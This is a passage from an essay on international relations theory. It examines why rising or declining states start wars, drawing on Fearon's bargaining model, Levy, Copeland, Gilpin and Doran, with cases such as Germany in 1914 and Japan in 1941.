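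This work contains two arguments that need separate evidence: that leaders attack when they expect their relative power to fall, and that slower growth makes a state aggressive. Only the first follows from the bargaining model. If slower growth means that a state's chance of victory will rise from 30 percent to 40 instead of 70, the state still gains by waiting. Beckley acknowledges in his article, in a passage quoted on a Tufts University page, that slumps may not immediately alter the balance of power. The slowdown must then lead to war in some other way, most likely through domestic politics or the search for markets and raw materials. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley describes how past rising powers in long slowdowns became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad as they tried to revive their economies and keep order.

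Germany and Japan fit the argument about relative power better than the one about slow growth. Responsible Statecraft (2022), reviewing the same book, says that Germany was losing ground demographically and Japan strategically. German industry was still expanding in 1914, and Germany's leaders worried mainly about Russia. Other slowdowns have not consistently led to war. The United States fought Spain in 1898, soon after a severe depression, but Japan did not turn to force when its long postwar boom ended in the early 1990s. By then Japan depended on the American alliance for its security, so slow growth may be dangerous only in states that already have an active dispute and are free to pursue it.

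Critics also doubt that China has peaked. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* warns against building policy on that forecast, though it accepts that China faces serious demographic problems. It quotes Brands and Beckley's estimate that China will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million older people between 2020 and 2035. These changes are fairly predictable because most of these people are already alive, but the effect on relative power is much harder to predict because it depends on productivity, military spending and how fast other countries grow. Agee (2025) points out that China has the world's second-largest economy and a rapidly modernized military. The risk of war depends on what Chinese leaders expect, and they may be less pessimistic about China's future than their critics are.

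### Japan in 1941

Japan shows how a state that has risen for decades can come to believe it must fight at once. It had been building modern industry and a modern navy since the late nineteenth century and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice stopped oil sales to Japan, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade.

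Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its navy now had to run on reserves that shrank every month. The American government had also begun a vast naval building programme in 1940, and many of the new ships would enter service from 1943. Japanese naval leaders concluded that they would never again have as good a chance as in late 1941.

Japan's leaders did not need to think they would probably win. Suppose Japan had a 40 percent chance of securing control of East Asia by fighting in 1941 and would have only a 10 percent chance after the American build-up. With d at 0.9 and costs of 0.1 for each side, as before, war would be worth 0.30 to Japan and peace at most 0.28. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government might choose a war it thinks it will probably lose. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of Southeast Asia, including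 the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

American negotiators wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina, and trade could have resumed if Japan had agreed. But Japan would still have depended on American oil, and Washington could have cut off the supply again to demand something else. Fearon describes a similar fear in Finland in 1939, when the Finns refused to give Stalin some small islands in the Gulf of Finland partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Even a modest demand can be hard to accept if conceding would weaken a state in later bargaining.

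The commitment problem explains only part of Japan's decision. Japan's own expansion had provoked the embargo, so its leaders had done much to create the emergency they cited as a reason for war. The army was also unwilling to abandon the war in China after four years of fighting and many deaths. Japan had no means of conquering the United States, so it could not take the whole prize, as the model assumes a victor does. Its leaders hoped instead that the Americans would tire of fighting and accept Japan's gains, which the attack on Pearl Harbor made much less likely.

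Japan's economy was several times smaller than America's, so the two were far from parity. Japan was a dissatisfied challenger, as power transition theorists would expect of the attacker, but it attacked because it was losing ground. In Copeland's theory, the attacker is a leading military power, whereas Japan was already weaker than the United States and falling further behind.

### Fear of being attacked first

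A rising state may also attack because it expects to be attacked. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

No peaceful division is safe when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. That advantage is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if it is attacked. Suppose state A wins 65 percent of the time when it attacks and 40 percent when its enemy does, and war costs each side 10 percent of the prize. A must then have at least 55 percent of the prize to prefer peace. Its enemy would win 60 percent of the time by attacking, so it must have at least 50 percent. Together they need 105 percent of the prize, so no division can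 satisfy both.

Powell explains this as another kind of power shift. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its prospects worsen while it waits. Both sides face this problem, however, so it is not enough to predict whether the rising or the declining state will attack.

An advantage from striking first can still make the rising state fire the first shot in a preventive war. In the earlier example with the larger shift, the rising state knows that its rival is about to attack and has a 30 percent chance of surviving the war. If striking first would raise this to 40 percent, the rising state should attack at once, even though it would have preferred to wait. It would then have started a war caused by the declining state's fear of the future.

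Such preemptive wars appear to be rare. Dan Reiter argues this, and Levy finds his argument persuasive. The few that Reiter identified include the First World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Fearon is cautious about attributing even the First World War to the advantage of attacking first. European leaders held extreme views on that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and the military case for striking first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks that such advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, and seldom cause a war on their own.

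### Leaders who do not want to wait

The bargaining model treats each state as a single cautious decision-maker. The deals Fearon describes depend partly on leaders who would accept half of what is at stake rather than gamble on an even chance of all or nothing. A leader who enjoys the gamble might refuse such a deal. Fearon compares this kind of leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have governed states, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. Woosang Kim and James Morrow's model of power shifts also includes attitudes to risk.

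More ordinary leaders may benefit from a war that harms their country. Powell describes a country in which one faction holds power and must share resources with another. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80 percent of the resources if it stays in office and 20 percent if it loses office. Suppose also that its chance of staying in office is 50 percent if there is peace and 90 percent if the country fights and wins. On average, it can then expect 50 percent of the resources under peace and 74 percent after a victory.

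If the country has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the prize, war is worth 0.54 of the prize to the country as a whole (60 percent of 0.9). The opposing state would concede up to 0.64 to avoid fighting, so a deal between 0.54 and 0.64 would benefit both countries. But the ruling faction would demand about 0.80, because peace is less likely to keep it in office, so it rejects the deal and fights. This happens only if the leader expects victory to help greatly politically. A government that is secure anyway has no such reason for war.

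A leader may also value the future less than his country does. In the first example, where the rising state's chance of victory will grow from 30 to 70 percent, it does better to wait, even if it gets nothing in the meantime, as long as it values the future more than one-third as much as the present. A country with decades of growth ahead would easily meet that condition. A ruler who is old or expects a coup next year may not, and he could prefer a poor chance of victory now to a much better one that would go to his successor.

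## Why would a declining leader start a war?

The bargaining model shows when a declining state would gain by attacking, but to apply it, a government must guess how far it will fall behind, whether its rival will become a threat, and whether anything short of war would help. Theories of preventive war are meant to explain when these guesses become pessimistic enough for leaders to fight.

### The preventive motivation

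In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy expects the preventive motivation, the fear of relative decline that can lead to preventive war, to be strongest when leaders believe that their state will decline quickly and fall far behind, that they will probably have to fight the rival eventually, and that they could win a war now with acceptable losses.

Weak states seldom attack preventively because they would probably lose. Levy adds that an overwhelmingly strong state also has little reason to attack, since a much weaker rival poses no immediate threat even if it is growing. The motive for preventive war should therefore be strongest in a state that could still win but expects to lose its advantage.

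Levy argues in *Preventive War* (2011) that leaders are more likely to fight over a permanent shift in power than a temporary one. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and he considers this the critical reason they chose appeasement. Leaders may also be more likely to fight over a fast shift. They cannot know how strong a rival will finally be, so they may take its fast growth as a sign that it will become much stronger. A fast shift also leaves them less time to rearm or find allies.

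Attitudes to risk may push declining states towards war and rising states away from it. In experiments that Levy cites, people typically prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth 20 or 30 percent more on average, but when they face a sure loss, they accept a gamble with a worse average result. A declining state faces something like a sure loss, whereas a rising state can expect to gain by waiting. Levy thinks these findings count against Organski's claim that the rising challenger attacks. They may not apply to cabinets, however, which deliberate for longer than experimental subjects and about much larger stakes.

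### From motive to decision

A government with a strong motive for preventive war may instead build up its forces, revive its economy, look for allies or come to terms with its rival. Domestic politics also affects the choice. In 1887 the head of the Prussian general staff, Helmuth von Moltke the elder, wanted preventive action against Russia. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck blocked several such demands from his generals and compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The army gained influence over German policy after he left office in 1890.

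Levy therefore treats the preventive motivation as one cause among several, and he knows of no war for which it was sufficient. Israeli leaders feared the effect of Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955, for example, but he thinks other conditions were also necessary for their attack the following year. Leaders with a preventive motivation sometimes prefer to provoke the rival into starting the war, so that the rival takes the blame.

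### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes these situations as windows. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing weakness. One change often produces both. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France before Russia finished its slow mobilization. New Russian railways would speed up that mobilization, ending Germany's chance to beat its enemies one at a time and exposing its eastern border.

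Van Evera argues that windows are more dangerous when leaders think conquest is easy, as many European officers did before 1914. If attackers have the advantage, a small lead may be enough to win a war and a small deficit enough to lose one. Levy thinks scholars should not exaggerate this effect, because an advantage for attackers matters most when two states are nearly equal, which is when he considers the preventive motivation weakest.

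Two enemies can also fear decline at the same time. Levy suggests that France feared a rising Prussia in 1870 while Prussia worried about French army reforms. In such a case, we cannot predict which government would attack just from knowing that one of them feared decline.

A good chance of winning does not seem to be enough to make a declining leader start a war either. Germany had an excellent chance in 1905, when Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution at home. German leaders rejected the military's calls for preventive war that year, and again in the crises of 1909 and 1912. By 1914 Germany's chances of winning were worse, but its leaders were more afraid of the future.

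### Copeland's dynamic differentials theory

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland explains how power shifts lead to war using the "dynamic differential", which is the gap in military power between great powers and how leaders expect that gap to change. He assumes that governments are rational, seek security and cannot be sure of each other's future intentions. A declining state may therefore attack a rival that is friendly today, because the rival's next government may not be. Unlike power transition theory, this argument does not require either side to be dissatisfied.

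Copeland expects the strongest military power to attack when it is declining, whether or not it shaped the international order. He can therefore count Germany as the dominant military power in 1914, while power transition theorists consider Britain the dominant state.

How deep and inevitable the decline appears depends on three kinds of power. Military power consists of the forces a state has now. Economic power is its current output, which can pay for more forces. Potential power includes the people, land and raw materials that could eventually produce more output. A state that leads in all three can usually spend more to protect its military lead. If it leads only in military power, it can expect to lose that lead once its rival develops.

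Suppose the leading state's army is worth 100 units and its rival's is worth 70, but the rival's economy is one and a half times as large. If both eventually spend the same share of output on equally effective forces, the rival will have 150 units for every 100 the leader has. An arms race would only make this happen sooner. Copeland therefore argues that the most likely attacker is a state with a strong army and poor long-term prospects.

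Even this state has choices other than war. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, its leaders can accommodate the rival, do nothing, try to deter it, start a crisis or start a war. They choose the policy that gives their state the best chance of survival, which requires judging whether a tough policy could stop the decline, whether it might lead to an unintended war, and how likely the rival is to attack once it is stronger.

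In a hypothetical case, a declining state has a 70 percent chance of surviving a war now but only a 30 percent chance later. If it provokes a crisis, war has a 20 percent chance of breaking out at once. If war does not break out, the crisis may halt the decline and so make the state safe.

| | Chance of survival: war now | Chance of survival: crisis | Chance of survival: waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
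| Rival has a 50% chance of attacking later; a crisis could halt the decline half the time | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rival has a 50% chance of attacking later; a crisis could not halt the decline | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Rival has a 10% chance of attacking later; a crisis could halt the decline half the time | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The 0.65 for waiting, for example, combines a 50 percent chance that the rival never attacks with a 50 percent chance of a war that the state has a 30 percent chance of surviving. The state should provoke a crisis if that might halt its decline, attack if nothing else would help, and wait if its rival is unlikely to attack. Its military strength is the same in all three cases, so Copeland's prediction depends heavily on what leaders believe about the future.

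### Why the number of great powers matters

Copeland thinks a declining state in a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, will start a major war only if it is much stronger militarily than each of the others. It may have to fight several of them, and even a victory over one could leave it too weak to face the rest. Suppose four great powers have 100 units of military power each, and one loses half its strength defeating another. It then has 50 units and faces two undamaged states with 100 each.

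Levy, citing Copeland, gives two reasons to expect preventive strategies to be more common in bipolar systems, where two great powers are far stronger than every other state. First, a victor weakened by war would still be safe, since it might have 50 units of power left when the next strongest state has only 20. Second, a declining state is less likely to find allies strong enough to protect it later.

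Copeland concludes that in a bipolar system a declining state may attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it ranks second. He points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs were all essentially equal when they went to war. If a second-ranked state can attack, the theory predicts only that a declining state will start the war, not that the leader will. He reports that declining great powers brought on both world wars and the seven major pre-1900 wars he examines.

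### Germany's fears in 1914

Germany in 1914 is Copeland's central case. According to Wikisum, it inspired his theory, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a good fit with a case he had not had in mind. Russia had about three times Germany's population and forty times its land. French loans were helping to pay for Russia's railways, and its military build-up would not be complete until about 1917. In early July, Bethmann-Hollweg told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows".

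Levy writes that the German army's leaders were confident they could beat Russia for years to come, but worried that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. They were therefore alarmed by Germany's decline relative to an alliance, which Germany's earlier conduct had arguably helped to unite.

In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how far these fears explain the war. Trachtenberg cites the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that Germany spent only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces just before the war. Ferguson thinks Germany could have afforded more, but its political institutions made the money hard to raise. If so, part of its military decline was avoidable and had domestic causes. Copeland, another contributor, thinks Russia's size made its long-term growth seem unstoppable.

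German military superiority, which Copeland's theory requires in a multipolar Europe, is also open to question. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined. But the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, told his Austrian counterpart that May that Germany did not have superiority over the French. He may have been thinking only of troop numbers. Still, a theory about leaders' decisions has to be based on the balance of power as they saw it, and Moltke thought Germany was barely a match for its enemies.

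### Did Germany want a general war?

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War. In his account, German leaders decided on war in December 1912 and used the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to start it. They wanted to make Germany a world power and hoped that victory would ease social tensions at home.

Trachtenberg checked Fischer's sources and found that several did not support his claims. Fischer cited a December 1912 memorandum as evidence that Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war, but in it the chancellor insisted that the army and navy keep their preparations from the public and avoid any press campaign. Bethmann-Hollweg also expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats, so he is unlikely to have seen one as a remedy for unrest.

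Copeland agrees that domestic politics did not drive the decision. But he goes further than Fischer on Germany's aims. He argues that its civilian leaders wanted a general war from late June 1914 and manipulated the crisis to get one. He sets out the disagreement by listing the outcomes that each government preferred.

| | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Germany, according to Copeland | Continental war with allies; local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |
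| Germany, in Copeland's summary of Trachtenberg | Local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
| France, according to Copeland | Status quo; negotiated peace; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

Copeland's main evidence is a change in German policy. In February 1913 Bethmann-Hollweg and Moltke both urged Austria-Hungary not to attack Serbia, but in July 1914 Germany encouraged it to take a hard line. He thinks Germany held back in 1913 because it needed time to build up its forces and finish work on the Kiel Canal. He also thinks Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight there, because Bethmann-Hollweg wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from settling their dispute. That same day, when the Kaiser hoped France might stay neutral, Moltke complained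 that the only thing still missing was for Russia to back out too.

Trachtenberg accepts that German leaders thought war would be better now than later, but believes they hoped for a local victory over Serbia and risked a larger war to get it. A diary entry about a meeting on 5 July records the general view that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Threats of war were also the main way to win concessions, so each side had a reason to delay compromise. By 30 July Bethmann-Hollweg was telling Prussian ministers that governments had lost control of events.

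Such regrets do not refute Copeland, since leaders can dread a war and still prefer it to decline. Moltke pressed for war even though he predicted that it would ruin European civilization for decades. But Copeland also has to show that German leaders preferred a general war to a victory confined to the Balkans, and part of his case depends on the word "still" in Riezler's diary. Riezler recorded Bethmann-Hollweg as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its enemies' alliance. Copeland takes this to mean that splitting the alliance was second best. It could equally mean that Germany would gain something whether or not war came. The evidence that German leaders feared decline is much stronger than the evidence that they had planned a general war from the start.

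Historians who favour shared responsibility point to similar thinking in France. General Édouard de Castelnau wrote on 30 July that, strategically, the French would never find a better occasion. Copeland replies that French leaders preferred peace while Russia was growing stronger, and were willing to fight only because they thought Germany had made war unavoidable. A state with a preventive motive prefers war to a peace in which it declines, whereas a state that is sure of being attacked may also want to fight sooner, even if time would otherwise favour its side.

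Jervis and colleagues also disagree about whether Germany's fears were justified. The historian Stephen Schuker argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds the fears reasonable. Knowing that leaders held these fears is enough to predict who attacks, whether or not the fears were justified.

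Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, had its own reasons for war, because its leaders thought Serbian nationalism threatened their empire. *Was the first world war a preventive war?* proposes calling a war preventive only if the preventive motivation was the primary cause and any others were clearly subordinate. The chapter applies this test to German decision-makers, then turns to Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia for an alternative explanation. Henripin's master's thesis, *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously* (2007), comes closer to power transition theory, concluding that the war resulted from a German challenge to the British-led order. All these interpretations are compatible with German fear of Russia, but they differ over how much of the war that fear explains.

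### Cold War crises

Copeland also applies his theory to crises that did not end in war. He argues that in each key crisis of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline started the dangerous phase. Soviet leaders confronted the West over Berlin in 1948, when a West German state was taking shape, and again in 1961, when East Germans were leaving in large numbers. In 1962 American leaders risked war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba because the missiles would have strengthened the Soviet nuclear position.

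Leaders in these crises had ways to limit their losses without a war. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba the following year. Nuclear weapons had also made a major war far more dangerous to the side that started it. In the earlier example, a state does best to provoke a crisis under conditions like these.

The theory is harder to test if a declining state may start a war, start a crisis or rely on deterrence, because almost any firm policy seems to fit. A researcher would first have to estimate how deep the decline was and how risky each policy was, then check whether leaders chose the policy the theory predicts.

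### How to tell a motive from an excuse

A government that wants conquest may claim that it has to stop a rising enemy. Levy warns that its behaviour can look just like that of a government with a real preventive motive. American leaders used fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to justify wars in 1991 and 2003, but we cannot tell from their public statements how much those fears influenced them.

Private records from before a decision are better evidence, though people still interpret them differently. Bethmann-Hollweg said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense" and stressed the influence of military advice, but by then he had an interest in sharing the blame. Trachtenberg has no doubt that preventive thinking played a role, but notes that the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann-Hollweg was thinking this way in July 1914.

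Generals may also recommend early action whatever the circumstances. Moltke said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Since German officers had pressed for preventive war in several earlier crises, their advice alone cannot explain why the government went to war in 1914.

Copeland's account of Germany is hard to disprove for a similar reason. He treats German aggression in 1914 as evidence of a preventive motive and German restraint in 1913 as evidence that its leaders were waiting for a better moment. Without independent evidence, the theory could explain any German policy. Copeland does have such evidence that the leaders were waiting, because the navy objected in December 1912 that it was not ready.

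### Declines without war

Most declining states do not attack. Britain did not fight the United States as it lost its lead, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this is too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are less likely to start one. Voters may reject such a war as immoral, and an elected leader would bear the burden now while his successors enjoyed the benefits. Copeland's theory leaves out differences between types of government, so it would miss this effect.

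Copeland could answer that many of these states did not meet his conditions. Britain had no army that could have stopped American growth. The United States in the late 1940s had a far larger economy than the Soviet Union, so losing its nuclear monopoly did not mean falling far behind.

Even if declining states started every major war, decline might still rarely lead to war. Suppose there were ten major wars and declining states started nine of them, while another hundred states declined without starting one. Knowing which state was declining would help us identify the likely attacker if war came, but fewer than one declining state in ten would have started a war. To estimate how often decline leads to war, researchers must also count the declining powers that retrenched instead of fighting.

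### Expectations about trade

In later work, Copeland gives more weight to leaders' expectations about trade. Leaders of a state that depends on foreign markets and raw materials have good reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue. If they expect other states to cut it off, they may foresee decline even while their economy is growing.

This changes the prediction for Japan in 1941. In a commentary published alongside Levy's article, Copeland argues that Japan went to war because trade restrictions that other countries adopted during the Depression made its leaders fear for their supply of resources. Such expectations help explain why Japan fought a stronger power, but if they can cause war, the attacker need not be a leading power.

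In a more recent book, Copeland argues that great powers have competed since 1660 mainly over commerce rather than territory and armies, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He even attributes the American Revolutionary War to colonial merchants' worsening expectations about trade, according to a review from the Independent Institute, although the colonies were not a great power.

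If expectations about trade matter this much, a leading state can influence whether a rising rival prefers to wait. Restricting trade to slow the rival's growth may convince its government that the country's position will soon get worse. That would give it the motive for war that Copeland originally expected a declining leader to have.

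## Does war come from a mismatch between a state's power and its place in the system?

A declining leader's fear and a rising challenger's resentment may both come from a mismatch between a state's power and its place in the system. Power can shift within a few decades, while borders, rules and influence often stay much as the last great war left them. Hegemonic war theory and power cycle theory both explain major wars by this mismatch. They deal first with how the international system adjusts to changes in power, and then with which state attacks.

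### Gilpin's cycle

The political scientist Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), describes a cycle that begins when the victors of a great war make peace. They divide territory and set rules that suit them, as the European powers did at Vienna in 1815. The system is then in equilibrium, meaning no powerful state expects a net gain from trying to change it.

The equilibrium breaks down because states grow at different rates. The dominant state, or hegemon, has to pay for the forces and alliances that protect its position. Meanwhile, its rivals copy its technology and methods, and its own people consume more and invest less. Suppose a hegemon produces 100 units a year and spends 10 on protection. Its economy grows by 2 percent a year, but its rivals' economies grow by 5 percent, and its protection spending must grow as fast as they do. After 20 years, it produces about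 149 units and spends about 27 on protection, which is 18 percent of its output, up from 10 percent.

The same growth makes it easier for rising states to demand changes, because the hegemon is less able to resist. Gilpin calls this condition disequilibrium. Governments can resolve it peacefully, but he thinks they have mostly resolved it through hegemonic war, a war that decides which state or states will govern the system. The victors then make a new settlement, and the cycle starts again.

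A hegemonic war involves nearly every state in the system, and the combatants accept few limits on how they fight. Gilpin finds that three conditions usually precede one: states have run out of room to expand, at least one great power believes its position will worsen with time, and leaders are losing control of events. He rejects the idea that such wars recur on a fixed schedule. The political scientist George Modelski proposed cycles of about a hundred years, but Gilpin objects that no one has found a mechanism that would produce them.

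### Prestige as a reputation for power

In Gilpin's theory, the hierarchy of prestige misleads governments more often than any other part of the old order. He defines prestige as "the reputation for power", meaning what other governments believe about a state's strength and its willingness to use it. Prestige works among states much as authority works within one, since a state that has it can usually get its way without fighting.

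States gain prestige mainly by winning wars, so their reputations become outdated as their power changes. Gilpin quotes the economist Ralph Hawtrey, who thought diplomacy could always replace war if governments could measure strength exactly. Because they can't, an underrated country may fight to prove its strength, as Fearon also suggested.

Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, in which a fight costs each side $20, shows how this could happen. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning has grown from 20 to 50 percent, but its reputation has not changed. Fighting is now worth $30 to the rising state ($50 less the $20 cost). The other government still believes that fighting would be worth nothing to the rising state ($20 less the $20 cost), so it sees no need to offer as much as $30. The rising state then does better by attacking than by accepting the offer.

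An outdated reputation has the opposite effect on a declining state. While others overrate it, it can bargain for more than its real strength would justify, and a war might expose its weakness. It has a reason to attack only if it expects to lose its remaining military advantage as well as its reputation.

### What a declining hegemon can do

Gilpin divides a hegemon's choices into ways of raising more resources and ways of reducing its costs. Each has drawbacks.

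| Choice | Gilpin's example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes or demand tribute | Athens demanded more from its allies | Taxpayers or allies may revolt |
| Use resources more efficiently | Imperial China kept improving its technology and organization | Groups that benefit from old methods resist reform |
| Fight a preventive war | Sparta attacked Athens | Leaders may lose control of the war |
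| Expand to borders that are easier to defend | Rome in its later expansion | New territory can bring new costs |
| Abandon some commitments | The later Roman Empire withdrew from its western provinces | Allies may defect and rivals may press harder |
| Share the burden with allies | Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902 | Allies may draw the state into their own disputes |
| Make concessions to the challenger | Britain conceded to the United States before the First World War | The challenger may demand more |

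He considers preventive war the most attractive way to reduce costs because it removes their cause. He claims that leaders who thought they had to choose between decline and war have generally chosen war, and he supports this with examples rather than a count of cases. His longest example, Britain before 1914, is evidence against the claim, since Britain settled its disputes with several rivals to concentrate on Germany.

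Concessions often come too late to prevent a war. Gilpin draws on the historian E. H. Carr's account of the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany, so at first Britain and France had little incentive to meet even its legitimate demands. Once Germany had rearmed and could enforce its demands, it took their concessions as a sign of weakness and asked for more. A dominant state thus has little reason to concede until the challenger is strong, and by then it fears that conceding will invite more demands.

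### Why either side may start the war

Gilpin's theory gives both sides a motive. A rising state should try to change the system when it expects to gain more than it would lose in the attempt, and a declining state may act before its advantage disappears. His book supports both predictions. Gilpin quotes the historian Shepard Clough, who found that in every case he reviewed, less advanced societies with growing economies attacked more advanced ones in decline. Within a few pages, Gilpin also writes that declining states usually fight.

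In *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), Gilpin acknowledges that the theory cannot predict who will start a hegemonic war, when it will begin or what its consequences will be. He adds that historians often cannot agree on who started a particular war. In his book, he had said that Sparta started the Peloponnesian War to crush Athens while it still could. In the article, he notes that most historians see the Megarian decree, Athens's trade sanctions against one of Sparta's allies, as the immediate cause. But he thinks one could equally argue that Sparta and its allies had already begun the war by the time of the decree.

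Leaders may also misjudge whether a state's power is rising or falling. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked when the Peloponnesian War began. Gilpin considers this largely irrelevant, because the Spartans believed that Athens was still growing and that their only choice was when to fight.

Gilpin compares his theory to the theory of evolution because he thinks both can explain the past without making testable predictions. It is therefore hard to tell whether disequilibrium causes hegemonic wars or historians just find it whenever they look back at one. There are also few cases. Levy reports that general or hegemonic wars have occurred at least once or twice a century since 1500, and the list changes with the definition. Gilpin's book includes the wars of Louis XIV and counts the two world wars separately, while his article leaves out Louis XIV's wars and treats the Second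 World War as a continuation of the First.

### Doran's power cycle

Power cycle theory is more specific about timing. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Charles Doran measures a state's relative power as its share of the total capabilities of the states in its system. Over many decades, this share tends to rise, level off and fall.

A state's share of the system's total power rises whenever the state grows faster than the system as a whole. But even if every state's growth rate stays constant, those gains eventually shrink and may turn into losses, partly because smaller states that grow even faster make up more of the total. A large state's own growth also raises the average it has to beat, so Doran describes it as increasingly competing against itself.

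Suppose state A starts with 100 units of output and grows by 10 percent per decade, state B starts with 20 and grows by 50 percent, and state C starts with 1 and doubles.

| Year | A's output | B's output | C's output | B's share of the total | Change in B's share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 16.5% | – |
| 10 | 110 | 30 | 2 | 21.1% | +4.6 |
| 20 | 121 | 45 | 4 | 26.5% | +5.4 |
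| 30 | 133 | 68 | 8 | 32.4% | +5.9 |
| 40 | 146 | 101 | 16 | 38.4% | +6.0 |
| 50 | 161 | 152 | 32 | 44.0% | +5.6 |
| 60 | 177 | 228 | 64 | 48.6% | +4.6 |
| 70 | 195 | 342 | 128 | 51.4% | +2.8 |
| 80 | 214 | 513 | 256 | 52.1% | +0.7 |
| 90 | 236 | 769 | 512 | 50.7% | −1.4 |

B's economy grows by 50 percent every decade. In the last decade it adds 256 units of output, more than in any earlier decade, but its share of the system's output falls because total output grows by 54 percent. B still has the largest economy of the three.

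Doran identifies four critical points on the curve. At each one, leaders who expected the old trend to continue turn out to be wrong.

| Critical point | What happens to the state's share | What the old trend had led leaders to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower turning point | It stops falling and begins to rise | Continued decline or stagnation |
| First inflection point | It is still rising, but each gain is now smaller than the last | Ever larger gains |
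| Upper turning point | It stops rising and begins to fall | Further gains |
| Second inflection point | It is still falling, but each loss is now smaller than the last | Ever larger losses |

In the example, B passes its first inflection point at about year 40 and its upper turning point at about year 80.

### Why a reversal of expectations is dangerous

Doran assumes that leaders usually predict the future by extending the recent trend in a straight line. This works well for most of the curve but fails at the critical points. If B's leaders in year 40 expect to keep gaining 6 percentage points a decade, they will predict a share of 62.4 percent in year 80. The actual figure is 52.1 percent, and the error grows the further ahead a government plans.

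Discovering the mistake can make leaders anxious and prone to overreact. In Doran's account, they come to accept uses of force they had once considered unthinkable. The danger is greater when several major powers pass critical points at about the same time, because each is reassessing its own future while trying to interpret the others' behaviour.

The shock also exposes any gap between a state's power and its role. Doran defines a role as the part a state plays in international affairs and that other governments accept. A state might be a protector of smaller countries, a mediator or a major lender. Roles change more slowly than power. Rising states often have less influence than their power would support, because others won't make room for them or because they prefer to put off the responsibility. Declining states often have more commitments than they can support, because their allies and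 their own elites want them to keep their old roles.

Doran's example is the Crimean War. Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slavs in the Balkans, which were largely under Ottoman rule. In the early 1850s, Napoleon III pressed French claims to protect Latin Christians in the Ottoman Empire. The Sultan refused to give Russia's claims equal recognition, and Russia occupied the Ottoman principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia. Doran places Russia at its second inflection point and Austria just past its upper turning point, so both governments were already adjusting to changed prospects when France challenged the existing arrangement.

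Doran's theory also suggests that a rising state will stop waiting for more influence at the upper turning point, when it can no longer expect to gain power. This resembles the argument about peaking powers, but he defines the peak by a state's share of power rather than its rate of economic growth.

The incentive to fight differs across the four critical points. A state at its upper turning point may have a motive for preventive war. A state at its first inflection point is still gaining power, so according to the bargaining model it would do better to wait. At the second inflection point, a state's prospects are better than its leaders had expected. Doran's explanation therefore depends on the shock itself causing war at the inflection points, through overreaction or false hope, which is a psychological claim that the shape of the curve cannot prove.

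### Testing the theory

Doran and Wes Parsons published an early statistical test in 1980, covering the major powers from 1815 onwards, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United States. They fitted a curve to each state's estimated share of capabilities to find its critical points. They reported that the wars major powers started near these points tended to be larger than those they started at other times. Since critical points occur on both the rising and declining sides of the curve, this result does not show whether rising or declining states are more dangerous.

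The political scientists Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama later questioned how reliably researchers can date the critical points. Doran recalculated the dates with an improved method and compared the results for 12 disputed points. Two stayed the same, five moved by no more than two years, and two moved by no more than seven. The other three, for Russia and the United States, changed because he used different data. The original method had also forced France's peak and Britain's low point to fall within the years the data covered.

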